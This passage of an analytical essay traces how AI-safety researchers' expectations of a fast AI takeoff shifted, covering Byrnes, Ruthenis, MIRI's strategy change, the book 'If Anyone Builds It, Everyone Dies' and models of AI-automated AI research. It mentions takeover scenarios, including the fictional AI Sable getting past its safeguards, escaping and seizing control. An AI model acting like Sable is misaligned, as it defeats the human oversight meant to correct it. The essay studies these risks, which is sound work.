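Kuran and Sunstein noted that people with a lot of information of their own may resist a cascade. Specialists know far more about AI than most residents know about toxic waste, so a cascade should be less likely among specialists on questions they have studied. But nobody has seen the kind of AI that might follow language models, so even specialists have little evidence about it except each other's opinions.

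One dissenter can greatly reduce conformity. Kuran and Sunstein describe an experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. When everyone else in the room had been secretly told to give the same wrong answer, a third of the subjects gave wrong answers too. When one of the others gave a different answer from the group, the rate fell below 1%.

### The possibility that specialists forget

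The best-known recent dissenter on takeoff is Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) estimated that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them readily agree when he asks whether a very different kind of AI might come first, but they answer his other questions about the future of AI as if it won't.

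The availability heuristic would produce answers like these. The researchers recall the possibility when a question names it, but it doesn't come to mind otherwise. This could distort a forecast. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 35% chance that superintelligence will need a new kind of AI, and gives a fast takeoff a 5% chance if language models reach superintelligence first and a 40% chance if a new kind of AI does. The overall probability should then be about 17%, but if the researcher forgets about new kinds of AI, the answer will be 5%.

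Byrnes's 95% figure is an impression. He supported it by looking through posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. The first 20 he saw all either concerned today's language models or assumed that these models would scale to superintelligence. If 95% of all posts fit that description, a run of 20 would happen about 36% of the time, but it would still happen 12% of the time if the share were 90%. Posts also show what people work on, which can differ from what they expect.

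His readers gave more direct evidence. One wrote that the conversation had focused so much on language models that "I just stopped thinking about" other kinds of AI, and that the essay now seemed obviously correct. Another was surprised that anyone found it new, since Yudkowsky's institute had made similar arguments for years. The first reader agreed that many of the points were old. That reader had changed their mind twice, and the second time an old argument was enough, without any new result. One comment can't show how common this is, but it describes the process that the salience explanation depends on.

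Byrnes also says that the researchers he disagrees with laugh that anyone ever believed the old scenario, rather than asking each other whether it is true. He cites Christiano, who counted Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would come from a small group as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. Academics told Field and colleagues that they feared looking like crackpots if they discussed an intelligence explosion at all. The two communities may therefore avoid discussing different parts of the older scenario.

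Byrnes says that most researchers disagree with him because they expect language models to scale to superintelligence and he doesn't. He puts this explanation ahead of salience. The researchers may have good evidence for their expectation, in which case their focus on language models is reasonable. The availability heuristic explains only why people who give a new kind of AI a real chance leave it out of their other forecasts.

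### Superintelligence on a gaming computer

If Byrnes is right, these researchers leave out a scenario close to the original basement story. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and somebody will eventually discover. His evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about a hundred million similar units, and he regards it as a single general method of learning, though nobody yet knows how it works. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the African savannah.

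He guesses that human-level AI of this kind could be trained and run on about one gaming graphics card. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing power that language models used in 2022. Measured against a model like GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²² operations, a fiftieth of the lowest figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

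Byrnes expects that getting from the stage at which the new method seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. By contrast, he says, the forecast *AI 2027*, which starts from language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He thinks the whole change would take at most two years and might happen within a week, during a single training run.

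Byrnes expects so little warning because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate what people have written, so they become useful early, but he thinks their abilities level off near what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. It would be worse than a language model at almost everything until it was nearly as capable as a person, so investors and journalists would have little reason to notice it until then. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it.

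This version keeps three of the older scenario's four claims: the takeoff is fast, one small group is far ahead, and its AI could take control. Self-improvement might speed up the takeoff, but Byrnes's scenario doesn't require it, because he expects each improvement to be easy once people have found the core. The best evidence against a local takeoff was that training runs are costly and designs are shared, but these are facts about language models and would not constrain an AI of this kind.

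If Byrnes is right, the most dangerous AI will stay obscure until shortly before it is too late, so people who judge the future by the AI they can see will overlook it.

Byrnes's essay gives few arguments for his numbers. He refers readers elsewhere for the gaming-card estimate and says he will not argue in the essay for his belief that language models can't reach superintelligence. One commenter complained that the essay mixes fairly uncontroversial points with much bolder ones supported only by Byrnes's intuition. The brain shows that a more efficient method of learning exists, but not that the first people to find one will go from obscurity to superintelligence in 30 person-years.

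### What gorillas can teach us about people

Thane Ruthenis had already attacked the assumption that today's AI is a guide to later AI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis 2023) argued that people use the word "AI" for two classes of system. Systems in the first class can model the world and plan in secret to reach their goals, and the only known examples are people and some groups of people. The second class contains whatever current training methods produce. Ruthenis thought that facts about language models are evidence about the first class only if the two overlap, and that anyone who believed they did should have to show it. As an analogy, the post says that studying gorillas' brains is poor preparation for winning a debate about moral philosophy with a human.

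Ruthenis accepted the research that found no secret plotting in language models, and took it to mean that these models were not generally intelligent and that someone would eventually build a system that was. Many other people concluded from the same research that the old fears were wrong.

In the post's example of how this could go wrong, a researcher correctly concludes that current systems are safe and stops thinking about the question. Later, the researcher removes a limitation from the design without noticing that the safety argument depended on it. Because the new system looks like the old one with a small change, the researcher still believes that AI is safe.

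"Nearly no data" means a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a decade of watching language models should barely change a person's probabilities. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the ratio at about 2 to 1 in favor of a slower takeoff, because people who expected one had correctly predicted enormous investment in AI before superintelligence. That ratio would lower a 50% probability of a fast takeoff to 33%, but a 90% probability only to 82%.

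A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that careful experiments on current models could reveal a lot about later ones. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by it. Ruthenis's argument is strongest about how a later AI would think. Much of the evidence against a small secret project concerns how people behave, such as how quickly they leak ideas and how soon investors fund a rival. That behavior would still matter if a new kind of AI arrived, unless the method were so cheap and quick to develop that people had no time to react, as in Byrnes's scenario.

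### Would something new arrive suddenly?

Some specialists take the possibility of a new kind of AI seriously and still expect a slower takeoff. The commenter who gave the 2 to 1 ratio sees about a 10% chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of such a jump at any time before AI is vastly superhuman. They give only about a 3% chance to something like the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI.

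The gap between 20% and 3% comes from Christiano's argument that worse versions of a technology arrive first. Early versions of a brain-like AI would waste computing power, so the commenter expects someone with a huge cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would fit it into the existing trend.

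The commenter estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player. How hard that increase is to get depends on how much hardware the AI already uses. A team whose AI runs on one gaming card could rent 300 cards the same day, but if the AI already fills the world's largest data center, its owners would have to spend years building more. The commenter and Byrnes disagree mostly about how large a computer the new method will be running on when it first does anything impressive.

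Byrnes replied that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of effort. He couldn't see what that bottleneck would be. One reader suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate inventions. Evolution would have added them one at a time, so each must have been useful when it appeared, and an AI with half of them should be noticeably clever. Another reader answered that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. Animals are good evidence that partly complete brains work, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because researchers may find the pieces in a different order.

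In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responded to people who think that AI is nothing to worry about because language models will never be generally intelligent. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers were nine years old, so their replacement might be nine years away. Deep learning, the wider approach that includes them, had lasted 16 years.

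These are middle estimates, and the replacement could come much sooner. In the usual form of the rule, an approach that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. Transformers have lasted nine years, so their chance of lasting three more is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something equally important replaces them in that time. For deep learning, the chance of replacement reaches 25% after just over five years. Alexander concluded that even people who think a new approach is necessary should not assume that they have decades.

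So far this supports Byrnes, who expects the new kind of AI in about 5 to 25 years. Byrnes and Alexander disagree about what happens next. Alexander thinks companies will keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If it stops working, he expects them to try alternatives researchers have already proposed, choose one, and continue from the same level at about the same speed. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to building up computing power that companies now have.

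If a new method is slightly better than language models, companies with huge data centers will use it to continue the trend. But if it is a thousand times more efficient, running it on the idle computing power in those data centers could lift AI far above the trend within months. Byrnes is talking about the second kind of method, while Alexander's reply works for the first. The record of past advances supports Alexander's reply, although his list has only six entries.

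A more general objection is that nobody can test a scenario about AI that doesn't exist. Byrnes expects the world to look ordinary until a year or two before superintelligence, but it may look just as ordinary if he is wrong, so an ordinary year is little evidence either way. The commenter with the 2 to 1 ratio similarly complained that the basement view predicts almost nothing about investment or the economic effects of earlier AI. Some parts of the case are testable, however. Byrnes says that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and he also made a forecast about research.

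### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like Google or a good programming editor, and did not think they would become good enough to work as independent researchers. His definition of a language model includes systems with further training, tools and other software around them, so it covers the AI systems of 2026.

In his essay, Byrnes also answered the common objection that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. He argued that the same reasoning would imply that someone must already have proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize.

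On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's language model, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

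Other results involved less human guidance. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that OpenAI had posted an unreleased model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and had withdrawn three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, wrote that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The LessWrong user djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

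No search engine or programming editor has done anything like this, so Byrnes put language models in the wrong category. But his forecast was mainly about AI research, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is right. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Proving theorems therefore doesn't show that a model can discover the core of intelligence.

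The results also weaken one of Byrnes's reasons for expecting a new kind of AI. He thought language models could not go far beyond existing human knowledge, but a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years is well beyond it. If the limit is much higher than he thought, language models are more likely to reach superintelligence themselves.

But Byrnes's use of the Riemann hypothesis still works now that the hypothesis has been proved, because the proof existed all along and nobody could find it. If language models can now find ideas that people have missed for so long, they may also find the method he fears sooner than human researchers would. Byrnes had considered this possibility and wrote that he wasn't sure it mattered to his argument, because the danger he cares about begins after the discovery.

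The same results count more strongly against Ruthenis's forecast that language models would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries" in which they invented new fields or revolutionized technology. The models have made great discoveries, though it is less clear that they have invented a field. Ruthenis could reply that the systems of 2026 are no longer mere language models, having warned in the post that a small change to the design might remove the old limits. But Ruthenis also argued that the limit on what these systems could do was the same as the limit on how dangerous they could be. If they have passed that limit, they belong to the dangerous class, and people can learn about that class by studying them. If they haven't, language models can do far more than Ruthenis thought while remaining safe. In either case, current AI provides more than "nearly no data".

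Specialists who assumed in 2023 that language models would keep improving were right about the next three years, whatever their reasons for assuming it.

### Attention after the headlines

If salience drove the change, specialists' attention should have followed products and news coverage more closely than research results. ChatGPT should have had a larger effect than GPT-3, even on people who had studied GPT-3. The rise of public concern in 2023 fits this well. Specialists' beliefs fit it less well. Most of those surveyed in August 2020 had already lowered their estimates for the single-AI scenario, and machine-learning researchers' views on an intelligence explosion hardly changed after ChatGPT. A salience explanation of the earlier shift would need an event that was vivid to specialists but not to the public, such as the release of GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. That release could not explain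 the views of anyone who had changed their mind in 2018.

If the salience of chatbots caused the change, people should also neglect possibilities that they admit when asked. An experiment could test this by asking specialists to estimate the chance that a new kind of AI will overtake language models and the chance of a fast takeoff. Half would answer the question about new AI first, and half would answer the takeoff question first. The order should not affect the takeoff estimates of specialists who had already allowed for a new kind of AI. If many had forgotten that possibility, those asked about it first should think a fast takeoff more likely.

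If this explanation is right, specialists will discuss self-improvement more over the next few years, because news about AI systems that prove famous theorems and write their makers' code has made it easy to imagine. This will happen whether or not the returns to self-improvement are high enough for an intelligence explosion. Specialists will pay little attention to a paper that reports real progress on brain-like learning in a small simulation, at least until someone turns the work into a product.

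## The case that the field's membership and research methods changed

A view can become less common in a field without anyone giving it up. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists expect a fast takeover by a single AI. Then 400 people join the field, and 40 of them expect it too. The share falls from 60% to 20%, even though none of the original 100 changed their minds and the number of people who expect such a takeover rose from 60 to 100. Someone who attended the field's conferences before and after would probably conclude that the field had abandoned the idea.

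Newcomers can change the share of the field that expects a single-AI takeover only if many of them join and their views differ from those of existing members. If 60% of both groups had expected such a takeover, the share would have stayed at 60% however many people joined.

### How many people arrived

The blog post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of people working full time on AI safety in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, at about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in areas such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025, its author's updated figures were about 600 and 500. On these estimates, at least 700 of the 1,100 people (64%) had joined within about three years, and more if any of the original 400 had left. If 60% of the original 400 and 10% of the 700 newcomers held the older view, the share of the field holding it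 would have fallen from 60% to 28%.

These counts are rough. They cover organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many academics and most Chinese groups. After the first count, one reader objected that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington had well under 10 researchers focused on safety, but the later count still gave it 20. A researcher at a Cambridge centre credited with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. A Berkeley centre was undercounted, at 10 people when about 18 worked there. In March 2026, Parmy Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Still, such errors are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

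Technical research grew slowly from 2010 until about 2020 and quickly after that, while policy work sped up around 2023. An influx of newcomers is therefore a much better explanation for a change in the field's balance after 2020 than for an earlier one.

### Why newcomers might think differently

Researchers can experiment on language models. They can train one to misbehave in secret, test whether their methods catch it, and publish results that another group can check. They can't do this with Bostrom's seed AI, because nobody has built one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects brain-like AI to take over before anyone puts it to use, even inside a company, so it would be just as hard to study.

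Papers, jobs and grants are therefore concentrated on language models. Of the roughly 620 technical staff in the 2025 count, about 300 worked at organisations specialising in language-model safety, testing models, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Many of the others did other kinds of experimental work. Only eight worked at organisations specialising in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, which had been the main research subject at Yudkowsky's institute. Byrnes was the only person in the category for brain-like AI.

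A researcher can sensibly work on the less likely of two dangers. Suppose someone gives a fast single-AI takeover a 20% chance and a gradual catastrophe a 10% chance. Because there is nothing to experiment on for the first danger, a career spent on it might reduce its probability by only one part in a thousand, while a career spent on the second might reduce its probability by one part in a hundred. The first career would lower the total risk by 0.02 percentage points and the second by 0.1, so the researcher would do five times as much good by working on the danger they think is half as likely. They would still put the first danger at 20% if asked, so their choice isn't an example of the availability heuristic.

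The work also attracts people who already expect it to be useful. Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky's latest book, writes that most people in the field expect future AI to have enough in common with today's systems for current research to be useful. "That's why they bother," she adds. Someone who thinks language models can teach us nothing about superintelligence has little reason to take a job studying them. Suppose half the people worried about AI expect a sudden jump in capability, and one in ten of them wants to study language models, compared with nine in ten of the rest. Then only 10% of applicants will expect a sudden jump, the same share as among newcomers in the example above. A consensus among those who get the jobs would be poor evidence about takeoff, because people who expect a sudden jump are less likely to apply.

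Two things weaken this explanation. First, if language models are the most likely route to superintelligence, the field has good reason to study them, and the change in methods is partly a result of the evidence. Second, newcomers have usually heard of the older scenario. Collier thinks most people in the field probably still chose to work in it because of Yudkowsky in some way. Those who read his arguments and were not persuaded have made a judgment about them, even though they never believed in the older scenario.

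### MIRI leaves the laboratory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, did the most to spread the older scenario, and it has changed direction several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It concentrated on building a community from about 2006, on agent foundations from 2013, and on a new program with much more engineering from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the 2017 program had "largely failed".

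In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) that the institute would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. His two main reasons were that the institute had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it expected. At a US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

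MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the new hope as an agreement between governments to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. The following month, in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down that development worldwide. In reply to a forum post by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". A colleague named Lisa disagreed with the change in a note to the January announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

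None of these reasons is that takeoff had come to look more gradual. The closest is a remark that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. Those staff now found it more plausible that people could build, with few or no new algorithms, an AI able to destroy the world. This made them less sure of one premise of the basement story, that an insight is still missing. It also made them more pessimistic, because it meant fewer obstacles to building such an AI.

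MIRI's move changed who was left doing research. If 30 of the 60 believers in the first example left for advocacy and nobody else moved, the share of believers among the remaining researchers would fall from 60% to 43%, again without anyone changing their mind. MIRI was small, with about 10 technical researchers by the 2025 count, but it had been the centre of the older view. Bostrom's institute at Oxford also closed in 2024.

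### What the 2025 book still needs

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, who is now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025), and that everyone will then die. They illustrate this with a story about Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic leaves thinking overnight. Sable works out how to get past its safeguards, escapes, and takes over the world within months.

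Yudkowsky and Soares mean to rely on only the last of the older scenario's four claims, that AI ends up in control, and they no longer insist that it must be one AI. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), MIRI researcher Max Harms defends their book against Collier's review. He points out that Sable can't improve itself much until people have already lost, and that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. They also write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to strike. In the book's online supplement, they say it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they write that a fast takeoff is possible, which is a reason to act soon, but that the outcome would be the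 same without one.

Collier doesn't believe the book's argument works without a fast takeoff. The book compares alignment to problems that engineers have to get right on the first attempt. She argues that if AI improves steadily, people will have many attempts because they can learn from weaker systems that fail. Harms replies that a weak AI's failed takeover would teach people something but would give them no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

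In the discussion under Harms's essay, Collier admitted that it was inaccurate to say the book depends on an intelligence explosion. She said it still needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, citing Sable, which learns overnight to change its own network to become smarter. Another commenter replied that earlier models in the book had already had similar thoughts but couldn't act on them, and that the three technical advances behind Sable were no stranger than those behind recent real models.

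Much of this disagreement is about how certain the book's conclusion should be. Collier accepts that building superintelligence would carry an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objects to the claim that it certainly would. Harms agrees that the book doesn't prove this claim. A serious risk doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because an AI that becomes dangerous gradually could still defeat people who had years of warning. But near-certainty is much harder to defend without a sudden jump, because it requires explaining why nothing people learned in those years would help. A Lawfare review also lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open.

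The omissions from Yudkowsky and Soares's book are a poor guide to what they believe. *IABIED* (2025), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, notes that they used to argue from a picture with "a pretty sudden foom". According to Harms, Yudkowsky still thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, and his default guess is still that the first AI to take off could seize everything. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that events in a story would feel less plausible if they moved too quickly. Yudkowsky, the scenario's most famous advocate, therefore published a book that does not rely on three of the scenario's four claims, though he apparently still expects them to hold.

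### Asking the same people twice

An ordinary survey can't show whether a view declined because new people joined the field or because existing members changed their minds. In each row below, 60 of the original 100 specialists started with the older view, and 400 people then joined the field.

| | Original 100 who hold the view at the end | The 400 newcomers who hold it | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
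| Entry only | 60 | 40 | 20% |
| Some of each | 40 | 60 | 20% |
| Conversion only | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A survey of all 500 would find 20% every time. Telling the rows apart requires surveying the original 100 again, a method called a matched panel.

AI Impacts set up a panel of past respondents for its 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. It contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, and asked them the questions they had answered before. Its 2022 report describes the panel but gives no results from it. The panel may have been too small to show much. If the 352 people from 2016 replied at the main survey's rate of 17%, about 60 would have replied, and each had seen only some of the questions.

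Without a panel that surveys the same people over time, even the steady answers about an intelligence explosion (51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022) are ambiguous. If half of the 2022 group had already been in the field in 2016, the 54% could be an average of 44% among these veterans and 64% among newcomers, which would mean that the veterans had lost confidence while the total barely moved. A panel of risk specialists would be even more useful, because theirs are the views that seem to have changed.

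### People who say they changed their minds

Several people have described changing their minds, though not all in the same direction. Yudkowsky moved toward expecting a faster takeoff in October 2017, after AlphaGo Zero, and slightly the other way by September 2021, after seeing how far computing power alone had taken language models. He has admitted that he was wrong to doubt neural networks for so long, though Collier complains that this hasn't changed his main argument.

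Harms reported a different kind of change in September 2025. He still thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but he realized from reading the book that the case for danger doesn't depend on one. Someone who changes their mind in this way may well stop mentioning fast takeoff while believing in it as much as before.

None of these people went from expecting a fast, local takeoff to expecting a gradual one. The best evidence that others did is still the August 2020 survey, in which 69% of risk specialists said they had lowered their probability for the single-AI scenario. These respondents were describing changes in their own views, so newcomers joining the field can't fully explain the shift in the years before 2020.

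Changes in the field's membership could explain much more of what followed. That survey went to 135 researchers, who would have made up about 12% of the field in 2025 if all of them had stayed.

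## Whether AI-run AI research brings back the fast-takeoff scenario

By late 2026, many people in this much larger field were talking about an intelligence explosion again, because language models were doing much of the work of building the next language models and outsiders had begun to measure how much this sped up progress. Anyone who had stopped expecting a fast takeoff because of earlier evidence now had these developments to consider as well.

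### A research department made of models

Bostrom's seed AI was a single program that rewrote its own code. In the modern version, a company runs many copies of a language model as agents that can each operate a computer and work through a long task without help. Some write code, while others design experiments, run them on the company's chips and interpret the results. The company uses the findings to train a new model, and copies of that model take over the research.

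AI-run AI research can slow down in more places than the process in the original fast-takeoff scenario. It needs data centers, months of training and, for now, people who choose the goals and check the results. But a company that already has the data centers can put an enormous number of agents to work as soon as one is good enough. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do every task in AI research, there could be many times more automated researchers than leading human ones.

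Eth and Davidson ask what would happen next if the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better software doesn't have to be manufactured, so it avoids sceptics' common objection to an intelligence explosion, that better chips take a long time to design and make. They use "software" to mean everything except the chips, including the design of the network, the training method, the data and the programs that let a model use tools. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the researchers have improved by an equally valuable amount.

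Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software, so after two months there are two researchers. Suppose that ideas then get harder to find so quickly that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two researchers need three months, and the four that follow need four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third just over a month, and the number of researchers in the equation becomes infinite eight months after the start.

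### The returns to research

Economists describe the same contest with a model in which research drives growth:

growth rate of software = constant × effort^λ / software^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance expressed a similar idea, but these exponents are numbers that people can try to estimate.

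When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software also doubles the research effort. The growth rate is then proportional to software raised to the power λ − β. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If λ = 0.8, each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, so the next takes about 15% more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

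| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 26 days | 30 days | 34 days |
| Third doubling | 23 days | 30 days | 40 days |
| Sixth doubling | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Time for software to improve a thousandfold | 174 days | 300 days | 605 days |
| Time for it to improve a millionfold | 217 days | 600 days | 8.3 years |

In the first column, software improves a thousandfold in under six months without any sudden jump in capability. The old scenario's defenders had often relied on such a jump, but Eth and Davidson point out that their own argument doesn't need one. The first three doublings also take a similar time in both columns, 79 days in the explosive case and 104 days in the one that is slowing down, so people inside the company might not know for months which case they were in.

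The ratio *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last. Eth and Davidson's calculation ignores duplicated work, which means setting λ to 1. Each doubling then takes 11% less time than the last when *r* is 1.2, and 19% more when *r* is 0.8.

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by counting how many times software doubles each time total human research doubles. For image recognition, Epoch AI put it at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of program ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then raised the figure to a best guess of between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and most gains in what models can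 do at all. The range for image recognition, the most relevant case they had, includes values on both sides of 1, so much of their confidence that *r* exceeds 1 comes from these adjustments, which are matters of judgment.

### Chips, experiments and training runs

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers may have found better methods mainly because they could run larger experiments each year. If so, many automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. For this reason, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range with the threshold well inside it.

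Better software partly makes up for the shortage of computing power by reducing how much each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Small experiments won't be enough if the important questions concern abilities that appear only in the largest models, because each experiment then has to grow as fast as the models do.

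Training time is a second limit. A company may need two months to train each new generation, however quickly its agents think. It could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If each run took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months, or into 20 months if each took 90% as long. But gains used to shorten training can't also make the model better, so the explosion would be slower, and Eth and Davidson thought it might be impossible to shorten the runs at all while keeping *r* above 1.

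Overall, they put the probability of an explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming constant hardware and no deliberate slowdown. Progress could still be fast without one. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about thirtyfold in ten months, starting when AI can already do all AI research. They thought this gain comparable to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI from all causes.

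An explosion would also end once software reached the limits of what it can achieve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, extends the model to include the distance to those limits and the initial speed-up from automation. The distance matters a great deal to the older scenario. If the limit is ten doublings away, growth in the first column of the table stops at a thousandfold after 174 days, whereas a limit two doublings away would allow only a fourfold gain, which is hardly an explosion.

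### How the idea returned

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, brought the argument to a large audience in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms, and argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year.

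The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI in 2024, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. It tells a story based on a similar mechanism, in which a leading company automates its own research, human-level AI arrives in 2027, and AI has taken over by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and video versions drew millions of views. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that an easily imagined story can make an event seem likely, so the popularity of *AI 2027* is poor evidence that its forecast is right. The forecast can be checked, however, because it gives dates.

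Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) provided data on AI doing research inside a leading company, which neither earlier work had much of. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

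Writing eight times as much code may speed up progress by much less than eight times. Favaro and Clark explain why with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing code had been half of all the work, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Anthropic had already run into this problem, because people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

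An explosion therefore depends on whether AI can take over the rest. Anthropic's results on this were mixed. When it asked models to speed up a small training program, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another test, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

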